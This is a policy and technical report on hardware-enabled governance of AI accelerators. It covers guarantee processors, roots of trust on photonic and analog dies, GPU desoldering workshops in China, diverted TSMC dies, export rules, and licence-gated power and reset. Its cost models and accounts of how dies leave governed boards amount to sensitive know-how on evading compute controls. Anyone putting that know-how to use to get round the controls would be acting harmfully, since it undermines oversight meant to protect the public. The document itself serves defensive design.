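# Binding AI compute dies that lack on-chip security to a board-level guarantee processor

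## The guarantee processor and the die it has to govern

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the matrix arithmetic that dominates the training and running of neural networks. Most accelerators in use are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Leading AI developers need accelerators in bulk, and few companies can produce them. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, according to Petrie and Aarne's *Part II* (2025), the technical volume of a series on governing such hardware. This concentration has led several researchers to propose rules for AI that work through the hardware.

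One such proposal centers on a guarantee processor, a small separate chip that sits beside an accelerator, monitors its activity and can enforce agreed rules on its use, such as a limit on the computation that goes into one model. Outsiders can audit a small, open design far more easily than a proprietary accelerator with tens of billions of transistors, and the same design could work with accelerators from different makers.

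A guarantee processor on a separate chip can govern an accelerator only while the two are connected, and someone can break the connection. An accelerator with its own security circuits may be of little use once removed from its board. Some accelerators may lack such circuits, particularly analog and photonic processors and perhaps some digital chips from young companies. Anyone who moves one of these to a board without a guarantee processor may gain ungoverned computing power. Proposed countermeasures range from cutting the accelerator's power to destroying it. To be effective, a countermeasure must still work after the accelerator has been removed from its board.

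### Dies, packages, boards and keys

The die is the piece of semiconductor that does the computing. Manufacturers mount it in a package, which holds one or more dies and connects them to a circuit board. The board supplies power, a clock signal and links to other machines. According to Petrie and Aarne, one unit in Nvidia's GB200 systems combines two GPUs, a conventional processor and two network interface controllers, which connect the unit to the data-centre network. A tray holds two units, and a rack holds 72 GPUs.

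"Desoldering a chip" nearly always means removing a whole package from its board. Removing a bare die intact from its package is a more delicate job. Desoldering therefore separates the die from the other components on the board, but not from those in its package.

Firmware is the code that handles a device's lowest-level functions. Under Secure Boot, a device starts only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Engineers call the hardware that checks this signature a root of trust. It holds a key or fixed code and can verify firmware, prove the device's identity or keep the device from running. A public key that nobody can overwrite is enough for checking the signature.

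A device needs a private key to prove its identity. In attestation, it uses the key to sign a statement about what it is and which software it has loaded, and a remote party checks the signature against a public key it already trusts. The private key can be stored in protected memory on the chip or derived from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit or structure whose random manufacturing variation yields an identifier or key that is hard to copy. With a PUF, the device measures this variation and derives the key each time it needs it, so there is no stored key for scanning equipment to read.

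### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) combines these parts into a design called flexHEG, based on an original concept by Dalrymple. Petrie and colleagues argue that rival states will hesitate to restrict their own AI development without assurance that the others are doing the same. Inspections thorough enough to give that assurance would expose secrets, and no inspector exists whom every major power would trust. They therefore propose to build that trusted third party into the hardware.

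Each AI chip would sit in a secure enclosure, a physical barrier against tampering, together with its memory and a guarantee processor. Several chips could also share one enclosure. The guarantee processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, with access to the instructions and data passing in either direction, and would encrypt and sign what leaves. Guarantee processors on many devices could then pool their records and certify, for example, that a developer trained a model with less than a given amount of computation, without disclosing the exact amount.

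Enforcement is optional in this scheme. The owner, a regulator or a quorum of states could load rules, such as requiring an unexpired licence for large computations. The guarantee processor could also require a firmware update at fixed intervals, for example every three months, and block the chip if none arrives. If someone breaches the enclosure, a separate detection system would erase the secrets inside, including the private key that signs the certificates, and could permanently disable the AI chip.

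The guarantee processor does not need as much computing power as the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could, for example, check the accelerator by redoing a sample of its work. Repeating the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell GPU would take roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing capacity. The processor also needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, cryptographic functions and trustworthy measurements of the accelerator. To guard against hidden backdoors, they suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips, or fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and letting the majority decide. They roughly guess that an added cost of 1 to 2 per cent would be tolerable, or about 5 per cent where regulation requires it.

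The most important choice for a removed die is where to put the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne distinguish integrated hardware, which the accelerator's maker designs in, from retrofitted hardware, which someone adds to a finished accelerator. If the guarantee processor is on the main chip, an attacker would find it much harder to alter the signals between it and the circuits it monitors. It would also be harder to divert some chips before they receive a guarantee processor, since the factory makes both in the same piece of silicon. However, integration requires the manufacturer's cooperation and a redesign that takes years, and it does nothing for chips already sold.

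Retrofitting avoids much of this. A guarantee processor could go into a spare expansion slot and read the accelerator's memory from there. It could also serve as the network interface controller or the server's management module. An existing prototype uses high-resolution measurements of power consumption. Petrie and Aarne warn that any of these retrofitted parts "may be easier for an attacker to decouple from the accelerator" than integrated hardware. They suggest adding a secure enclosure, which can also be retrofitted. The binding would then depend almost entirely on the enclosure, because an ordinary expansion card or network controller is not otherwise bound to the die.

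Their category of integrated hardware includes both guarantee processors on the main chip and those that the maker builds into the circuit board. Only the first kind has the advantages just described. If somebody lifts the chip package off the board, a guarantee processor on the board is in the same position as a retrofitted one, however early the maker planned for it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares flexHEG with two other ways to count an accelerator's operations. One spreads thousands of small off-switches across the die, which gives redundancy but leaves each switch exposed on the chip's surface. The other repurposes the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100. This is the cheapest option but, in Ansari's view, the weakest against a determined opponent, because engineers designed those counters for debugging. A single guarantee processor in an enclosure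 is easier to protect physically than scattered switches, but it is also a single point of failure. Ansari rates on-chip metering as a whole "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototypes, and notes that nobody has yet published how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic went through a guarantee processor. The power-measuring prototype does little to contradict that rating, since it measures a chip from outside and does not control it.

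### What sits on the compute die

How much a guarantee processor loses when someone removes the die from the board depends on what else is on that die. In an ordinary digital accelerator, the arithmetic units share the die with memory, control logic and small general-purpose processors. A young company's digital chip uses the same kinds of circuit, so it could physically contain a root of trust. Open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already exist. If such a chip has no root of trust, the reason is cost, schedule or priorities.

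Analog in-memory chips compute in a grid of wires, called a crossbar, with a memory cell at each junction. Each cell stores one weight, a number the network learned in training. Input signals enter along the rows, each cell scales the signal by its weight, and the results add up along the columns. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) calls this technology mature and mentions a 64-core chip from IBM. The converters between digital numbers and analog signals have to be on the same die or a neighbouring one. If the cells keep their contents without power, a removed die still holds the last weights written to it.

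Photonic processors do the same sums with light, and the one that Meyer and colleagues built in Heidelberg shows the division of labour clearly. Its silicon photonic die has nine inputs and three outputs. Modulators at the inputs set the brightness of the incoming light, modulators at each crossing dim it in proportion to a weight, and photodiodes turn the summed light back into electric current. Almost everything else is somewhere else:

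- A separate light source, based on a second chip of silicon nitride, supplies several wavelengths at once.
- A commercial electronics board generates the input signals at 4 billion samples a second and reads the outputs at 2 billion. It also carries the programmable logic and the processor that prepare the data.
- Amplifiers for the output, and the converters that set the weights, are separate units again.

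The photonic die is wire-bonded to a small carrier board, which plugs into a larger one, and the whole system fills a standard rack unit. Weights exist on the die only as voltages that the external converters supply. Rewriting all the weights takes 62 milliseconds. The system also needs calibration data to convert each desired weight into the right voltage, because the modulators respond unevenly and interfere with one another. Even with calibration, a single pass has an error of about 19 per cent, and averaging four passes reduces it to about 11 per cent.

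A die like this performs the multiplication and little else, and none of the parts listed lets it tell one board from another. A die with no secret and no memory of its board will work on any board that supplies the same inputs. This can be called the reproducible-inputs argument. Those inputs may still be hard to supply, because someone would have to provide the light, the fast converters and the calibration. In the Heidelberg machine, the electronics, mainly the converters and amplifiers, use more energy than the optical core.

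Commercial designs pack the same functions much more tightly. Lightelligence, a photonic computing company, built the PACE accelerator with more than 16,000 photonic components. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) reports that the logic, memory and control functions are on a companion electronics chip. The two dies lie face to face in one package, and *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the control signals originate only micrometres from the photonic parts they drive.

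*A New Kind of Computer*, from the American company Lightmatter, describes six chips in one package, with photonic cores stacked against control dies. Liu and colleagues give the number of photonic cores as four, which leaves two dies for the control electronics. Each photonic core also contains the analogue and mixed-signal circuits it needs to operate (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). Dedicated circuits have to stabilise each of the processor's roughly one million photonic elements, because temperature disturbs them.

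So "the photonic die has no security" can describe two different situations. Someone can take the photonic chip out of the Heidelberg rack without the control electronics, but desoldering a Lightmatter or Lightelligence package also removes the control electronics and any root of trust in them. Leaving those electronics behind would require separating dies that the manufacturer bonded together at very fine pitch. Not all photonic hardware is so tightly integrated. Manufacturers usually make photonic and electronic chips separately and join them afterwards, and *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* lists side-by-side mounting on a circuit board among the common methods.

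None of these machines is yet a serious substitute for a GPU. Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second, about one-sixtieth of the 3,958 trillion that Nvidia advertises for its H200, though the comparison is rough because the number formats differ. Lightmatter presents the processor as research and says its current business is connecting chips to one another. The problem of ungoverned photonic dies should be settled before the products arrive.

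### Who has a root of trust

Nvidia's H100 is the best-documented case. *SoK*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, surveys 51 designs for trusted execution environments on accelerators. These environments protect code and data from the rest of the system. The paper uses the H100's hardware root of trust as its example of an attestation module. Petrie and Aarne add that Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processor cores on the die, and that the security logic running on them appears to have been formally verified, meaning checked mathematically. They also note that Nvidia does not claim its confidential computing features withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Secure Boot can also be defeated physically, because a well-timed electrical disturbance can make an unprotected device accept unsigned firmware.

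Apart from the H100, the survey has only three entries from industry. These are schemes from Arm, AMD and Intel for connecting a host processor to accelerators in general, and they don't describe any particular accelerator die. One academic entry, ITX, is relevant to newer companies. It is a Microsoft design for the Intelligence Processing Unit, a digital accelerator from the British firm Graphcore, and it includes both an encryption engine and an attestation module. A design from outside the large chip companies can evidently have these functions. Finding out how many others do would require checking each maker's documentation for each product, and the idea that start-ups' chips generally lack them remains an assumption.

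The survey's list contains no photonic or analog in-memory processor. Lightmatter, and Liu and colleagues at Lightelligence, describe packaging, control and precision at some length but mention neither secure boot nor a root of trust. Both texts are about performance, so the omission does not show that the hardware lacks these features, and either company's control electronics could house a root of trust. Photonic hardware may also be able to supply its own identity. *LightIN*, a programmable photonic chip with a separate electronic control module, has been used to realise photonic PUFs.

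A maker's statement that its product "has a root of trust" does not establish where that root of trust is. In the designs that Wang and colleagues classify as accelerator-side, the security hardware may be in the accelerator, on its board, or in an extra device between the accelerator and the host. A root of trust on the board protects well against malicious software, but not against a person who removes the accelerator from the board and takes it.

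### Two adversaries, and two scales

Petrie and Aarne divide the adversaries of such a system into covert and overt. A covert adversary breaks the rules only if it expects to go unnoticed. Companies under domestic regulation are covert adversaries. The risk of whistleblowers limits them to a few trusted employees, and random inspections limit them to methods that leave little trace, or to a few devices that they can plausibly report as lost. Even so, a covert scheme can involve dozens of employees, as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests did. States that have signed a verification treaty are also covert adversaries, and may have hundreds of specialists. An overt adversary, such as a state that openly abandons a treaty, doesn't mind being caught. It could put thousands of experts to work on its accelerators and has no reason to hide an empty socket.

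A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough against a covert adversary, because it shows afterwards that someone opened it. An overt adversary will not care about being detected, so stopping one takes a tamper-responsive enclosure, which erases keys or disables the die when opened. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, on the model of international nuclear inspections, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. That is a sensible standard while inspectors still have access, but it offers no protection once a state has expelled them, and it helps little if someone has already moved the die to a place inspectors don't visit.

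The number of devices matters as much as the attitude. To steal the weights of a valuable model, an attacker may need to compromise only one device. To escape a licensing rule, Petrie and Aarne note, a state might have to modify thousands or millions, and then the success rate, the equipment and the time per device decide whether the effort pays. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that working out a method costs *F* once, that applying it costs *c* per device, and that a share *s* of *N* attempts succeeds. Each usable device then costs

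*F* / (*sN*) + *c* / *s*.

If, to use invented figures, *F* is 10 million dollars, *c* is 2,000 dollars and *s* is 80 per cent, each usable device costs about 1.25 million dollars with ten devices and 3,750 dollars with ten thousand. A countermeasure that only makes the method harder to find raises *F*, which adds little to the cost per device in a large operation. Protection against the conversion of thousands of dies has to come from work the attacker must repeat for each die, or from something that ruins a good share of them during conversion.

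## How dies leave governed boards and get reused

Workshops in China already make a business of moving powerful processors between boards. They take apart Nvidia's best gaming cards and solder the processors and memory onto new boards made for servers. These cards have no guarantee processor, and the workshops convert them because the originals are too bulky for a server. Their work shows how hard removal is when nobody has tried to prevent it, and a countermeasure has to make it harder. Dies can also go missing before anyone mounts them on a board. The best-known case involved an estimated 2.9 million dies.

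### Graphics processors on new boards

A graphics card consists of a circuit board, a GPU, memory chips and a cooler. Some versions of Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 have coolers so large that the card takes up four slots in a computer. A card with a blower, which uses a single fan to push hot air out of the back, takes up only two, so several fit side by side. In late 2023, as US export rules ended sales of the 4090 to China, a Baidu forum member described visiting a factory that converted 4090s to this design. According to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*, workers there moved the GPU and memory chips to a compact board with a blower. The factory sold the stripped boards and coolers, sometimes for less than $50, when a complete card cost over $2,700 in China, so nearly all the value was in the chips. The factory had reportedly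 received its stock before the ban, so the conversion was not necessarily a way around the rules.

The fullest account of the process covers the next model, the RTX 5090, which Nvidia does not officially sell in China. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* summarises a video about CT, a Shenzhen company, by Ajian Talk, a creator on the Chinese site Bilibili. CT tests every retail card before taking it apart and sets the faulty ones aside. Industrial rework machines then lift off the GPU and memory, workers clean the chips and renew their solder, and automated equipment places the parts on a new board to within 15 micrometres. CT runs each finished card for 24 hours and power-cycles it repeatedly before shipping it. Up to eight cards fit in one server chassis. The video's host also claims that CT converts only the best-performing chips, but CT would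 benefit from buyers believing this.

TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes robotic arms, automated soldering and visual inspection, and says the GPUs work exactly as they did before. It also draws on a Bilibili video, possibly the same one, so it adds little independent support.

A second video appeared in October 2026. The original had disappeared by the time the Hong Kong outlet HKEPC shared it, according to *Leaked Video Shows How Chinese Factories Are Stripping RTX 5090 GPUs*. A Russian report, *Вот куда уходят все (почти) GeForce RTX 5090* (2026), describes hundreds of cards in the footage, some in pieces and some under test, and says the converted cards apparently keep their standard 32 gigabytes of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* puts the national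 total at "probably thousands" of cards a day but gives no count to support this. Playtech's *Mii de plăci video Nvidia RTX 5090, dezmembrate în fabrici din China* cautions that nobody has independently verified all the details of the footage, and that the number of cards, their origin and their destination are unknown.

Photographs and videos from almost three years show the process on two generations of hardware, which is good reason to believe it works. The number of cards that go through it is much less certain. A thousand a day would be about 365,000 a year, enough to matter to a state trying to escape a licensing rule, but the footage supports only hundreds.

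Neither Tom's Hardware nor TechRadar gives the price of a conversion or the share of chips that survive it. Card prices offer a rough clue to the survival rate. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, and by October 2026 Playtech found American resellers asking $8,500 to $10,000. A workshop that pays even half of that loses thousands of dollars with every GPU it ruins, and it could hardly stay in business if it ruined many. Damage does happen, and VietTimes' *Trung Quốc tìm cách qua mặt Mỹ để sở hữu chip* reports that the wrong heat or procedure can destroy the GPU, the memory or the solder joints. According to CafeF's *Hàng trăm card RTX 5090 bị tháo lấy chip*, the buyer also gives up the warranty, and the converted card's lifespan depends heavily on the quality of the soldering.

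### Moving a package and moving a bare die

When the trade press writes that the workshops move the GPU "die", it means the package. The factory attaches the package to the board by melting a grid of solder balls, and a workshop can melt them again to remove it. Repair shops use the same kind of equipment to replace faulty chips, so the machines and skills are widely available.

Taking a bare die out of a data-centre accelerator is a different job. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the logic dies, which do the computing, share a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each made of several memory dies. The logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, usually a passive piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, and thousands of tiny connections run between them. Nvidia's Blackwell has two logic dies and eight memory stacks in one package.

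A single logic die can measure up to about 850 square millimetres, or nearly three centimetres on a side. Anyone who wanted to reuse it would have to separate the thin silicon from thousands of tiny joints, and usually from the resin between them, without cracking it. They would then need a new interposer with matching connections and a packaging line to attach the die. If the manufacturer has permanently bonded dies into a stack, there may be no solder to melt. Companies that analyse chips do open packages, but they only have to identify the die, so it need not work afterwards.

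Most people who want to reuse an accelerator have no reason to extract the bare die, because the whole package is more useful when it includes the memory. A data-centre GPU's package does, so it is simpler to move than a 5090, whose memory chips the workshop has to transfer one by one. Extracting the die becomes attractive only when something else in the package prevents reuse, such as a root of trust on a neighbouring die.

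The difficulty also depends on who packaged the chip. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced HBM stacks shipped on their own, but a chip that included HBM could still be exported if its computing performance stayed under a limit. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, alleges that companies used this exception to ship memory for recovery. According to the report, Samsung's distributor CoAsia Electronics supplied HBM to the design-services company Faraday, which had a packaging firm mount it beside a cheap logic die. Chinese companies could then desolder the memory. Patel and his co-authors think the packager deliberately used weak, low-temperature solder to make this easy.

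They point to a steep rise in CoAsia's revenue after the controls took effect, which is circumstantial and is not evidence about the solder. Five months later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that they believed the trade had stopped, because the revenue had returned to normal. Others have nevertheless repeated the allegation as fact. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that the memory went to China, was removed from its packages and ended up in Huawei's processors.

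If the allegation is true, a packager can choose how easy a package is to take apart. Any plan that relies on packaging to keep a die next to its guarantee processor would therefore need a packager with no interest in helping the buyer, and a way for inspectors to check the joints.

### Dies that never reach a governed board

Someone who obtains dies before packaging doesn't need to desolder them from a board. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, obtained dies this way for its Ascend processors, although the United States had barred it from using the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside Ascend processors. According to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China to the US Commerce Department (2026), the Chinese design company Sophgo ordered the wafers as if for its own products and then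 diverted them to Huawei.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei received 2.9 million dies in this way, which would be enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, with two each. This estimate is less certain than the finding that TSMC made the dies. The committee's letter refers to millions of dies but cites SemiAnalysis, so it does not independently confirm the estimate. SemiAnalysis also values the wafers at about $500 million, but its founder, Dylan Patel, said in the ChinaTalk interview *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that he had not been able to validate a figure of that size himself.

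Together, the two estimates imply a price of roughly $170 per die, a tiny fraction of what a finished accelerator costs. But the dies were unusable without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each 910C needs about eight HBM stacks, and Patel and colleagues counted 13 million stacks in Chinese hands, enough for 1.6 million packages. They expected memory, not logic dies, to limit production from the end of 2025. Epoch AI also treats memory as the main constraint on Huawei in 2026, and its model projects that the stockpile of foreign memory will run out during the year.

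Huawei also had the advantage of having designed the die, so it already had the package design, boards, firmware and software, and lacked only the manufacturing. Most recipients of diverted dies would be using another company's design and would have to reconstruct or steal much of this. The case is still discouraging for board-level governance, because a guarantee processor never controls a die that leaves the supply chain before being installed beside it.

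### The foundry due-diligence rule

The United States addressed this route with a legal control in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, explains its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, often cannot tell how powerful the finished product will be. Before the control, its main warning sign was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company combine it into a package that exceeded the legal performance limit. A customer could also misstate what the chip did.

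The rule reverses the burden of proof. Foundries and outsourced packaging companies must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one is a controlled AI chip, and that they need a licence to export it anywhere in the world. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* lists three original ways to overcome the presumption:

- The chip's designer is on a list that BIS has approved, or meets the criteria for an "authorized" designer.
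- The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and attests to what the chip can do.
- A packaging company on a second approved list packages it.

The last two keep the die with a known company until it is in a package, which closes the gap between foundry and packager. They do not address packages that are removed from the board later. The presumption applies mainly when a foundry or packaging company exports logic chips, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), and it does not cover the categories for finished computers. It therefore does not apply to a workshop that buys 5090s from a retailer and desolders the GPU packages, although other export rules may apply to the cards.

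The due-diligence rule's legal status was uncertain for much of 2025 and 2026. Its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce that regulation, and foundries could have concluded that the due-diligence rule had lapsed too. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes the due-diligence rule as still in effect. A July 2026 letter to BIS, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, describes the resulting loophole as still open. In August, the House committee's chairman asked BIS to settle the matter, but added that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule throughout.

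On November 19, 2026, BIS issued an interim final rule, effective the same day, that formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says BIS has also narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for chips from such designers. As of the end of 2026, the control on diverted dies is therefore in force and stricter than the original. It could still change, since BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

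The new version will affect young chip companies most. Holland & Knight note that a designer headquartered outside Taiwan and two groups of favoured countries cannot count as authorized, which excludes Israeli firms unless BIS has already approved them. The presumption concerns advanced logic chips, so a photonic die made with an older process would probably not trigger it, though its control electronics might.

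### What a reused die still needs

A processor can't run without a board, so whoever takes only the processor has to replace everything its board supplied. The RTX workshops and Huawei did this in different ways, and a start-up's chip would pose problems that neither of them faced.

- A new board has to match the package's connections exactly. Companies such as Gigabyte and PNY sell their own versions of the 5090, so the knowledge needed to build one already extends beyond Nvidia. A start-up's chip may exist on only one kind of board, from one maker.
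- Memory comes along inside the package of a data-centre GPU. The RTX workshops transfer it separately, and Huawei had to find it elsewhere.
- Power and cooling are demanding but ordinary engineering. A converted 5090 draws 600 watts, and any competent server builder can supply that and remove the heat.
- Firmware is not an obstacle in these conversions, because a genuine Nvidia chip still accepts Nvidia's own signed firmware.
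- Software matters as much as hardware. CafeF names CUDA, Nvidia's widely used programming platform, as one reason why AI companies want the 5090. A chip with few users may depend on tools that only its maker distributes.

Changing the hardware around a chip, rather than reproducing it, can require inside knowledge. One Chinese technician claimed in December 2025 that workshops commonly double the memory of the RTX 5080 to 32 gigabytes. Maruccia, in *Modders are upgrading Nvidia RTX 5080 cards to 32GB of VRAM*, thinks the workshops probably rely on information leaked in the 2022 hack of Nvidia. If he is right, a single leak can help independent workshops for years, and a countermeasure that depends on secret documentation may fail for every device at once.

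A fully working card still falls short of a data-centre system. VietTimes points out that data-centre GPUs can have more memory, faster memory access and dedicated links to one another, all of which matter for training very large models. Someone who moves a data-centre package keeps its internal memory but has to rebuild the links. A converted accelerator is therefore most useful for work that fits on one device or a few, unless the new owner can also supply the network.

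### What reuse costs

A simple model shows which of these obstacles matter most. Let *A* be the cost of acquiring an accelerator, *R* the cost of removing its package, *B* the cost of the new board with its power supply and cooling, and *s* the share of packages that survive removal. If the workshop finds the failures before it assembles anything, each working device costs

(*A* + *R*) / *s* + *B*.

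In an invented example, an accelerator costs $10,000, removal costs $200, a new board costs $1,500 and 90 per cent of packages survive. Each working unit then costs (10,000 + 200) / 0.9 + 1,500, or about $12,800. Of the $2,800 above the purchase price, $1,500 is for the board, about $1,100 is for ruined packages and only $200 is for removal. This excludes one-off costs such as designing the board.

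Changing one invented figure at a time gives the following costs:

| Change | Cost per working device |
|---|---|
| No change | $12,800 |
| Failures appear only after assembly | $13,000 |
| Removal costs $2,000 instead of $200 | $14,800 |
| Half of the packages survive | $21,900 |
| One package in ten survives | $103,500 |

Making removal ten times as expensive adds only $2,000. Ruining half of the packages adds about $9,100, because each failure wastes a whole accelerator. A defender therefore gains much more by making removal destroy chips than by making it slow, at least while the accelerators are expensive. The reverse holds for cheap dies. At Huawei's implied price of $170 each, losing half would cost very little, and memory and packaging would make up most of the total cost.

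The base case raises the price of an accelerator by 28 per cent. That increase is unlikely to deter anyone who badly wants ungoverned computing power, given that resellers have asked more than four times the launch price for a 5090. An owner of governed accelerators has even less to pay, having already bought them, but risks losing the governed work that each ruined chip could still have done.

For a photonic part, almost every term changes. Removal could cost almost nothing in a machine with a plug-in carrier, like the one in Heidelberg. In a finished product, it could cost more than for a GPU if someone has to detach optical fibres and realign them. The board term, *B*, becomes the largest uncertainty because it has to cover any optics and electronics outside the package. For tightly integrated designs like those of Lightmatter and Lightelligence, *B* may be closer to the figure for a digital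 chip.

Photonic and analog parts also add a cost *K* for calibration, which the new owner has to obtain or repeat for each die. A digital chip usually passes or fails a test, but an analog chip can switch on and still be too inaccurate to use, which may show only once the whole system is running. In the worst case, the workshop then loses everything it has spent on the device, and the cost per working device becomes (*A* + *R* + *B* + *K*) / *s*. With a $10,000 board, $1,000 for calibration and 70 per cent survival, all invented, and the other figures as before, each working device would cost about $30,300. A test bench that could check dies before assembly would lower this cost, as would reusing the boards from failed attempts.

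An analog in-memory chip falls between the two. Its converters are on or beside the die, so it needs a simpler board than a photonic part, but it still needs calibration. Any weights still stored in its cells could make it worth more than its computing power alone.

The comparison so far counts devices without accounting for their large differences in speed. If photonic processors lag GPUs in speed as much as Lightmatter's does, nobody would convert them to save money, even if removal were free and every die survived.

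## Gating power, clocks and reset

An accelerator needs power at the right voltages, a clock signal to time its circuits, and a reset signal that holds those circuits in a known state until power and clock are steady. The board normally supplies all three. A guarantee processor that controls them can keep the accelerator from running until its owner has permission, even if the die has no security. This is one of the easiest countermeasures to add to a young company's chip because the maker would not have to redesign the die.

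The idea is close to ordinary engineering practice. *Designing the Hardware Off-Switch for AI Accelerators*, a blog post by the design company Promwad, recommends connecting an accelerator's power and reset lines to a separate controller with its own firmware, so that the switch still works when an attacker controls the host computer. This is a vendor's advice, and the post includes no test results.

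### Starting a governed board

The Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75* shows where the controls could go. The Open Compute Project is an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, and its OAM standard describes a module that carries one or more accelerator chips and plugs into a baseboard. The baseboard supplies about 48 volts, which regulators on the module convert to the voltages the chips need. The regulators stay off until the baseboard sends an enable signal.

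Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a suitable licence check. That design puts the check in thousands of small circuits inside the die, but a guarantee processor on the board could run the same check. Combined with the OAM start-up order, it would work like this:

1. The guarantee processor starts first, on its own power supply. It keeps the accelerator's regulators off and its reset line active. The usage allowance in its memory is zero.
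2. It generates a nonce, a random number for a single use. The owner passes the nonce to the authorizer, which could be a regulator or a group of states.
3. The authorizer signs a licence for that nonce. The guarantee processor checks the signature against a public key and adds the licensed amount to the allowance.
4. The guarantee processor enables the regulators. As the accelerator's voltages rise, the reference clocks start.
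5. The module signals that its voltages are stable. At least 100 milliseconds later, the guarantee processor releases the reset, and the accelerator loads its firmware and begins work.
6. The allowance falls as the accelerator runs. If it reaches zero before a new licence arrives, the guarantee processor shuts the accelerator down.

This is a dead-man's switch, because the accelerator stops unless someone keeps renewing permission. Petrie prefers it to an "off" signal because chips may be in unknown, shielded places without an internet connection, where no signal would reach them. If an owner hides an intact board from the authorizer, its licence runs out.

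The OAM standard has a shutdown procedure for severe overheating, in which the baseboard stops the clocks, releases its signal lines and cuts the power. A guarantee processor could use the same procedure when a licence expires. It should give warning first, because a sudden shutdown destroys any work done since the last saved copy.

### Renewing the licence

The nonce stops an owner from using one licence twice. A million boards each using two licences a day would use 3.65 billion in five years. With nonces of 128 random bits, the chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would then be about 1 in 10²⁹.

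*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that does not need this exchange. Each licence is a small signed file containing a chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip accepts only licence numbers higher than the last one it used. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. An authorizer can issue these files in advance, so an owner could stockpile them in case the authorizer stops issuing them. Requiring a fresh nonce for each licence prevents this, because a licence cannot be issued before its nonce exists, but every renewal then requires a new exchange.

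Short licences let an authorizer stop the boards quickly, but they leave little time to repair a failed connection. The off-switch design allows licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backups. If licences last three months, as in an example from Petrie and Aarne, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. A state that abandons a treaty could keep computing until its last licences expire.

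Restarts cause a practical problem because, in both of Petrie's designs, the chip loses its unused allowance when it loses power. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or between eight and nine a day, though an interruption need not involve a loss of power. A board-level guarantee processor has an advantage here because it can stay on and store the allowance while the accelerator restarts.

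The scheme also gives great power to whoever holds the signing keys. Someone who stole them could license any number of boards, and someone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable all the boards. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign together.

### Throttling and metering

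On an intact board, a guarantee processor can also slow the accelerator down. Two lines in the OAM connector select normal power or one of three reduced levels, and another line signals an emergency reduction. A guarantee processor could use these lines when the accelerator's licence is about to expire, without losing the job in progress. However, the module has to respond to them, so the guarantee processor still needs to be able to cut the power.

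Power consumption gives a rough measure of work. Petrie and Aarne note that power readings are difficult to falsify without physical modifications and could help identify the type of workload. A power meter can set an upper limit on the number of operations, though it cannot count them. If an accelerator performs at most *η* operations per joule and has used *E* joules, it has performed at most *ηE* operations.

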